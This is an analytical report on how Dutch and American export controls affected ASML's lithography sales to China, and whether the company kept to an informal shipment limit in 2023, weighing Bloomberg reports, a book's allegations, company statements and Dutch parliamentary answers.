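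Wennink attributed the demand to China's need for chips. He said that China made more than half of the world's investment in renewable energy, was building a huge electric car industry and imported more semiconductors than oil, so it made sense for the country to produce more chips itself. This is plausible, but it is hard to separate from fear of the controls, because a country worried that others might cut off its chip supply would buy the same machines.

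Sales by other toolmakers are weak evidence of whether Chinese plants were hoarding equipment of every kind. AJOT noted that China's share of sales fell at the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research, which seems to count against hoarding. But American rules had restricted both companies since October 2022, and Applied's financial year ended in October 2023, before the last months of the rush.

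### What the 10% to 15% estimate measured

ASML's early forecasts were about its total sales, wherever the machines went. In January 2023 the company expected no material effect on that year but said it could not yet judge the longer term, according to DutchNews.nl's *Details of Dutch US chip technology deal sketchy*. In March it extended the forecast to its longer-term scenarios, saying they were based mainly on worldwide demand rather than detailed assumptions about location. In June it again expected no material effect, because there was enough demand in other countries to make up for lost Chinese trade, according to DutchNews.nl's *ASML sees “positive developments” but maintains 2024 forecast* (January 2024). After the American rules of October 2023, ASML expected that the regional split of its sales would probably change but the overall outlook would not.

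Wennink first gave a figure for China on the October call, when an analyst asked what percentage of that year's shipments to China would fall under the restrictions due to apply from 1 January 2024. He answered "between 10% and 15%". On 24 January 2024 he specified that the Dutch and American rules combined affected 10% to 15% of ASML's 2023 system revenue from China. He assumed that ASML would get no licences to ship the NXT:2000i and later models to any Chinese customer, or to ship the NXT:1970i and 1980i to a handful of advanced plants.

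That is 10% to 15% of €6.4 billion, or about €0.64 billion to €0.95 billion. It equals 2.9% to 4.4% of ASML's worldwide system sales in 2023, and 2.3% to 3.5% of its total sales, which include servicing and upgrades.

Some reports, such as TechNode's *ASML forecasts 10-15% sales drop in Chinese market this year* (2024), presented this as a prediction that the restrictions would cut Chinese sales by that much in 2024. Wennink had only said how much of 2023's business ASML could not have done under the 2024 rules. Total sales could still grow if sales of the machines that remained available rose by more than the loss, and system sales to China rose by about 40% in 2024.

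### How the forecasts turned out

| Year | ASML's total sales | China's share of system sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | €27.6 billion | 29% |
| 2024 | €28.3 billion | About 41% |
| 2025 | €32.7 billion | About a third |
| 2026 (forecast) | €44–45 billion | About 20% |

ASML correctly predicted that its total sales in 2024 would be similar to those in 2023. Its long-term scenarios, which it kept defending and repeated in its annual report (ASML, 2023), put sales at €30 billion to €40 billion in 2025 and €44 billion to €60 billion in 2030. Sales in 2025 were in the lower part of the range for that year, and the forecast for 2026 already reaches the bottom of the range for 2030.

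The regional split changed as forecast, but much later and only after China's share had first risen. That share was still 42% in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Edge Singapore. That October, the new chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said he expected Chinese sales to fall "significantly" in 2026 from their very strong level in 2024 and 2025 (Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML says China sales to dip ‘signficantly’ in 2026* (2025)).

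In the third quarter of 2026 ASML had record sales of €11.66 billion, including €3.29 billion from servicing and upgrades, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高，部分客户就2029至2030年设备采购表达意向* (2026). That leaves €8.4 billion for machines. If China's share was close to the 20% ASML expects for the year, customers there bought about €1.7 billion of machines, compared with €2.4 billion in the same quarter of 2023.

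### What the accounts leave out

The controls may still have cost ASML sales. Its accounts record the machines it sold, but not how many more it would have sold without the controls. ASML had record sales in 2026 because of the boom in artificial intelligence, which would have happened with or without the Dutch rules.

The most obvious gap in Wennink's estimate is EUV sales. He started from 2023 sales, when EUV sales to China were already zero, so his estimate doesn't count the EUV revenue ASML lost there. ASML earned €9.1 billion from 53 EUV machines in 2023, or about €172 million each. If Chinese chipmakers had bought, hypothetically, five a year at that price, ASML would have earned another €860 million a year, which is close to the top of Wennink's estimate.

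The estimate probably understates the DUV loss as well. Dassen said on the October call that most Chinese customers had "gotten the message" the year before and had moved to mature and mid-critical chips, so the number of advanced plants had gone down "dramatically". A plant that gives up on advanced chips no longer needs the best immersion machines, so the American controls of 2022 had already reduced the business that Wennink was measuring. Each lost sale also costs ASML years of revenue from servicing and upgrades, and Dassen warned that selling fewer high-end immersion machines to China could lower the company's profit margin.

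Wennink argued that ASML would sell elsewhere what it could not sell to China. China still imports advanced chips, he told the January press conference, and somebody has to make them. This argument is good when ASML cannot make enough machines, as in 2026, because it will find another buyer for an immersion machine that cannot go to China. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that even ASML's plans to raise capacity by 30% in 2027, and possibly by another 30% in 2028, fall short of demand. The argument was much weaker at the start of 2024, when the first Dutch rule was taking effect and ASML expected its immersion sales to fall.

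The controls may also have led to some sales. Chinese chipmakers without EUV needed extra immersion machines for multipatterning, and any that feared further restrictions had a reason to buy early. ASML's reported revenue includes all of these sales, so the net cost of the controls in 2023 and 2024 could have been well below the gross loss, or even negative.

The rules may cost ASML the most in the future, if Chinese machine makers learn to replace it. In October 2026, Fouquet did not see them as a competitive threat, saying that their progress was not significant and that they lacked motivation, according to 财新网's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026).

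## Did ASML keep to the limits set before the ban?

Nothing on the public record shows that ASML broke the law in 2023. It shipped more of its best immersion DUV machines to China that year than American officials had expected, and it did so under Dutch licences once the law required them. It is much less certain whether ASML kept to the informal shipment limit, because neither government has published it and journalists' sources have described it in two different ways.

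### The transition licences and the Huawei phone

The Dutch licence requirement began only in September 2023, which left three periods with different rules for the NXT:2000i and later models:

| Period | Dutch licence | What limited shipments to China |
|---|---|---|
| January to August 2023 | Not required | Only the informal limit |
| September to December 2023 | Required, and ASML had some | The licences and the informal limit |
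| From January 2024 | Required, and ASML expected none | Dutch refusals |

Trade minister Van Leeuwen confirmed the dates in February 2024 in *Vragen van het lid Zeedijk* (Zeedijk and Van Leeuwen, 2024), his written answers to a member of parliament. He added that the government had granted "a few" licences for China since September and that one licence can cover several shipments. He did not say how many machines were involved.

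According to Bloomberg's *US Pressured Netherlands to Block China-Bound Chip Machinery* (2024), ASML had licences to ship "three top-of-the-line" machines to Chinese firms until January 2024. This probably means three models, since one licence can cover several machines. The transition licences then ran out, and the government began refusing new ones that year, as Reuters' *Dutch PM set for high-stakes China talks on chip export policy* reported. News outlets often date the Dutch "ban" to 1 January 2024, although the law did not change that day.

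Few machines were at stake. Wennink estimated that the new rules would have blocked at most 15% of ASML's 2023 machine sales to China, or about €0.95 billion. The two newest models cost €80 million to €90 million each, according to DutchNews.nl's *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence*, so that sum would have bought about a dozen of them. Wennink told Bloomberg in January 2024 that "ninety percent" of ASML's Chinese business involved mature technology, which fits his estimate.

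But even a few machines worried the US government after Huawei released a new phone at the end of August 2023. Its processor was a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC, and Bloomberg reported that October that SMIC had used ASML's immersion machines to produce it. The phone went on sale before the licence requirement began, so SMIC cannot have made its first chips on machines shipped under the transition licences. But the chip showed what SMIC could do with such machines, which gave American officials more reason to stop the remaining deliveries.

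Dutch politicians disagreed about what to do. In October, after the United States extended its own rules to some of ASML's machines, three parties in the lower house wanted the cabinet to defend the company more strongly, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Dutch politicians angered by U.S. move to block ASML exports to China*. Some officials accused the Americans of bullying. In November the justice minister, Dilan Yeşilgöz, said the government should have acted sooner to limit the exports, AJOT reported.

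### The cancelled shipments

Late in 2023 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called the Dutch government about immersion machines due to go to China. Dutch officials asked the Americans to contact ASML directly. American officials then asked the company to halt some scheduled shipments immediately, and ASML cancelled shipments of a limited number of machines, according to Bloomberg's anonymous sources. Bloomberg could not establish how many.

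The Dutch government's answer was strange, because it had issued the licences and could withdraw them. The American request had no obvious legal force. The US rule of October 2023 covered the older NXT:1970i and 1980i, but not machines already on the Dutch control list. With a valid Dutch licence, ASML could probably have refused the request.

On 1 January 2024, after Bloomberg's story appeared, ASML announced that the Dutch government had "recently" revoked part of a licence to ship the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i in 2023. The exact date of the revocation is unclear. ASML said it affected a small number of customers in China and that it expected no material effect on its 2023 results. The company promised to comply with the law and mentioned its talks with the US government about the October rules, but it did not mention a request to cancel anything.

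Bloomberg's sources said ASML cancelled the shipments because the Americans asked, while ASML said the Dutch government had withdrawn its permission. Both accounts can be true if the request came first and the revocation gave ASML a formal reason not to deliver. A supplier that has promised a machine is in a much better position with its customer if it has lost its licence than if the US government has merely asked it not to deliver. This order of events is only a guess, because nobody has published the date of the revocation.

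The licence would have expired within weeks anyway, but the revocation still mattered to the buyers because a machine that missed the 31 December deadline would need a new licence, and ASML did not expect to get one. The effect on ASML's accounts was much smaller. If three machines had been cancelled, for example, the lost sales would have been about €255 million, just over 1% of the company's machine sales that year.

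China's foreign ministry accused the United States of "hegemony" and said the Netherlands should honour existing contracts, Bloomberg reported. Shares in SMIC fell by as much as 3% in Hong Kong, and those of Hua Hong, another Chinese chipmaker, by 2.8%. ASML's share price hardly changed.

In the Dutch parliament, Zeedijk asked what had changed since the government granted the licences, whether the United States had requested the revocation and whether it had promised anything in return. Van Leeuwen would not discuss individual licences or talks with allies. He said officials assess the risk of unwanted end use and can revise an earlier assessment. He also wrote that advanced chips can help develop weapons, and that Dutch military intelligence had confirmed China's interest in Dutch lithography expertise.

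Those were reasons to refuse the licences originally, but they don't explain why the government changed its mind within four months. Concern about the Huawei chip had grown during the autumn, and Sullivan had called. American pressure probably decided the timing, though the Dutch government has never confirmed this.

### Did ASML break the law?

ASML needed no Dutch licence for immersion machines before September 2023, and it held some licences after that. No one has publicly alleged that ASML shipped a machine after losing permission. The revocation does not imply an offence either, because the minister can withdraw a licence on grounds of foreign or security policy alone.

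ASML could still have broken the law if it had obtained a licence by giving officials false information. The closest thing to such an allegation is a report, based on Baazil and Koc's book, that the Dutch government felt "misled". That could mean ASML made a false statement in a licence application, but it could just as well mean that ASML broke an assurance or that a number turned out higher than officials expected.

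In June 2026, some American officials said anonymously that they had signs ASML was not acting in good faith, citing exports of EUV-related equipment (DutchNews.nl, 2026). They declined to provide evidence, and ASML denied the exports. The next month, the Dutch trade minister told parliament in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen* (Sjoerdsma, 2026) that the authorities had no reason to take enforcement action at that time. His answer concerned the EUV allegation, so it does not clear ASML over the 2023 shipments.

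### Did ASML exceed the informal limit?

The limit first became public in a Bloomberg story, which The Japan Times carried on 26 January 2024. According to people familiar with the arrangement, the US and Dutch governments had agreed that, for the months before the new restrictions took effect, ASML would give customers outside China priority for its immersion machines. When demand elsewhere fell, the company successfully lobbied the Dutch government for licences to ship more of them to China. This disappointed American officials, who had expected the agreement to keep deliveries down, but the sources said ASML "didn't violate the letter of the agreement" (quoted from AJOT's copy of the story).

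Baazil and Koc's book gave a harsher account in November 2025. 3DTested's *ASML allegedly offered to spy on China for the US*, which draws on an NL Times report, describes a gentleman's agreement that ASML would deliver only a limited number of DUV machines already under contract. According to the book, Wennink sold more than that. Rutte, then prime minister, told him that ASML "was venturing into dangerous territory" and that the Dutch government felt misled and humiliated. Rutte said that Washington wanted the Dutch to regain its trust and that it was in ASML's interest to help.

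Whether ASML kept to the limit depends largely on whether it was a rule about priority or a maximum number. For example, if ASML can build 20 immersion machines and customers outside China want 16, putting those customers first leaves four for China. If they then postpone half their orders, ASML can send 12 machines to China without making anyone else wait. That would follow the priority rule but exceed a maximum of four.

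In 2023, chipmakers elsewhere postponed deliveries, and ASML supplied Chinese customers instead. Under a priority rule, ASML could do this and keep to the letter of the agreement. American officials could still feel cheated, because they had presumably assumed that strong demand elsewhere would keep China's share small.

If the limit covered only machines that ASML was under contract to deliver, it is less clear whether ASML kept to it. Wennink said that ASML had booked most of its 2023 shipments to China in 2022, so he could have argued that ASML was meeting existing obligations. But the phrase "limited number" suggests that the governments did not mean every outstanding order. Neither account gives the number, and neither makes clear whether the limit covered only the newest models or also older immersion machines such as the NXT:1980i. If the older machines counted, the excess could have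 been much larger.

The two accounts also differ over the Dutch government's role. Bloomberg's sources said the government had permitted the extra shipments, while the book says it felt misled by them. Van Leeuwen's answers support Bloomberg's account on one important point, because they confirm that the government licensed some exports to China after September. Officials could hardly claim they didn't know about those exports.

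They could have been surprised by shipments made before September, while ASML did not yet have to ask permission. The licensing officials could also have approved exports without Rutte knowing how many machines were involved, especially as one licence can cover several shipments. Or perhaps the government blamed ASML for a decision the government itself had made, once the White House complained. No public evidence shows which explanation is right, but all of them make it hard to hold Wennink solely responsible.

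The book is not an independent check on Bloomberg's story, because Baazil and Koc both covered ASML for Bloomberg News. For the book, they returned to high-level sources from the negotiations and found new ones. They say they spoke to more than a hundred people in the governments and companies involved. Most remained anonymous to avoid disrupting negotiations, losing their jobs or attracting the attention of foreign intelligence services. Baazil and Koc say several people with direct knowledge support each important revelation, and that they found their sources inside ASML without the company's help.

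This is a serious standard, but readers cannot check whether the authors met it for a particular conversation. The account may have changed from "didn't violate the letter" to a broken agreement because the authors had better information, since people may have spoken more freely once Rutte, Wennink and Biden had left their posts. The authors may also have found different sources more convincing the second time.

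ASML's *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025) rejected the accusation on 20 November, calling it false that the company "would or did consciously and willingly break any agreement" with the Dutch, American or any other government. Before the book was published, ASML had told the authors in writing that statements in it were highly inaccurate and damaging, and had reserved the right to take further action. The company firmly denied breaking any agreement on purpose, but its statement does not rule out that it shipped more than American officials had in mind, or that it understood the agreement differently.

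Sanne van der Lugt, a China expert at the Leiden Asia Center, went further in *ASML deserved better* (2025). She mainly criticized a Dutch television report about ASML parts sold to Chinese customers, but also called the story of the broken gentleman's agreement a "thinly sourced scoop". She wrote that Koc had told her privately, with another China expert present, that the US government had deliberately leaked him information for some of his ASML stories.

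If she is right about the leaks, claims that suit Washington deserve more caution. But leaked information can be accurate, and she did not say which stories she meant. Bloomberg's January 2024 story also contained a point in ASML's favour that an American official trying to damage the company would have had little reason to supply.

Based on these accounts, ASML probably shipped more than the limit the US government thought it had secured. Whether it exceeded an agreed number is unproven, and Bloomberg's first account suggests that it did not.

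### Was ASML bound by the limit?

An agreement between two governments does not by itself bind a company. The Dutch government could have made the limit binding by writing it into a regulation or, from September, by refusing licences. ASML relies on this division of responsibility. When the television programme Nieuwsuur (2025) asked whether it felt responsible for deliveries that could strengthen China's military, ASML began its written reply by saying that the Dutch government decides what Dutch makers of chip machines may export. Van der Lugt agrees that export policy is the government's job, and thinks blaming ASML lets politicians avoid responsibility for their decisions.

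This argument is legally strong, but it would be weaker if Wennink had promised Rutte to keep to a certain number. New rules take months to prepare, and in the meantime a government may have only a company's word to rely on. A chief executive who breaks his word has acted badly even if no court could punish him.

The reported rebuke suggests that Rutte believed he had such an assurance. But no published account quotes a promise from Wennink, and he had said in January 2023 that ASML had no representatives at the governments' talks. If he knew of the limit only as an agreement among officials, lobbying them for more licences was a legitimate way to change it. If he had accepted a fixed number, he should have asked before exceeding it, even in the months when he needed no licence.

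The extra shipments may have hurt ASML, whether or not they were legal. Bloomberg reported that the United States took further steps, including the October 2023 rules and the request to cancel shipments, after the agreement failed to hold down deliveries. The Huawei chip gave Washington another reason to act, so it is impossible to say how much ASML's shipments contributed to these steps.

### The alleged offer to inform on Chinese plants

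The book's most damaging claim concerns the servicing of Chinese customers' machines. By April 2024, the United States was pressing the Dutch government to stop this servicing. Lithography machines need constant maintenance (Fortune, 2024), so losing ASML's engineers could cripple a Chinese plant over time.

According to 3DTested's summary of the book, Wennink suggested that ASML keep servicing the machines while its engineers reported on developments inside the Chinese companies. They could do this because they regularly entered the plants and worked with Chinese engineers. The book quotes a senior American official as saying that ASML could be "Washington's eyes and ears in China". That phrase made headlines, but it is weak evidence of what Wennink offered.

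ASML called any reference to an offer to act on a government's behalf "factually incorrect" and "significantly misleading". The two sides may be describing the same conversation differently. Export licences can require a company to help check that a buyer uses a machine as promised, and Wennink could have argued that the US government would know less about Chinese plants if ASML's engineers left. An official might have heard that as an offer to collect intelligence. Regular reports on customers' technical progress would have gone much further, and would be hard to reconcile with Wennink's later insistence that ASML had obligations to its Chinese customers.

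He had a motive to propose something, since ASML stood to lose servicing income and its customers' trust. But the only public evidence for the offer is anonymous accounts, and the company denies it outright. The claim about extra shipments has stronger evidence, because Dutch licences and ASML's own sales figures partly support it.
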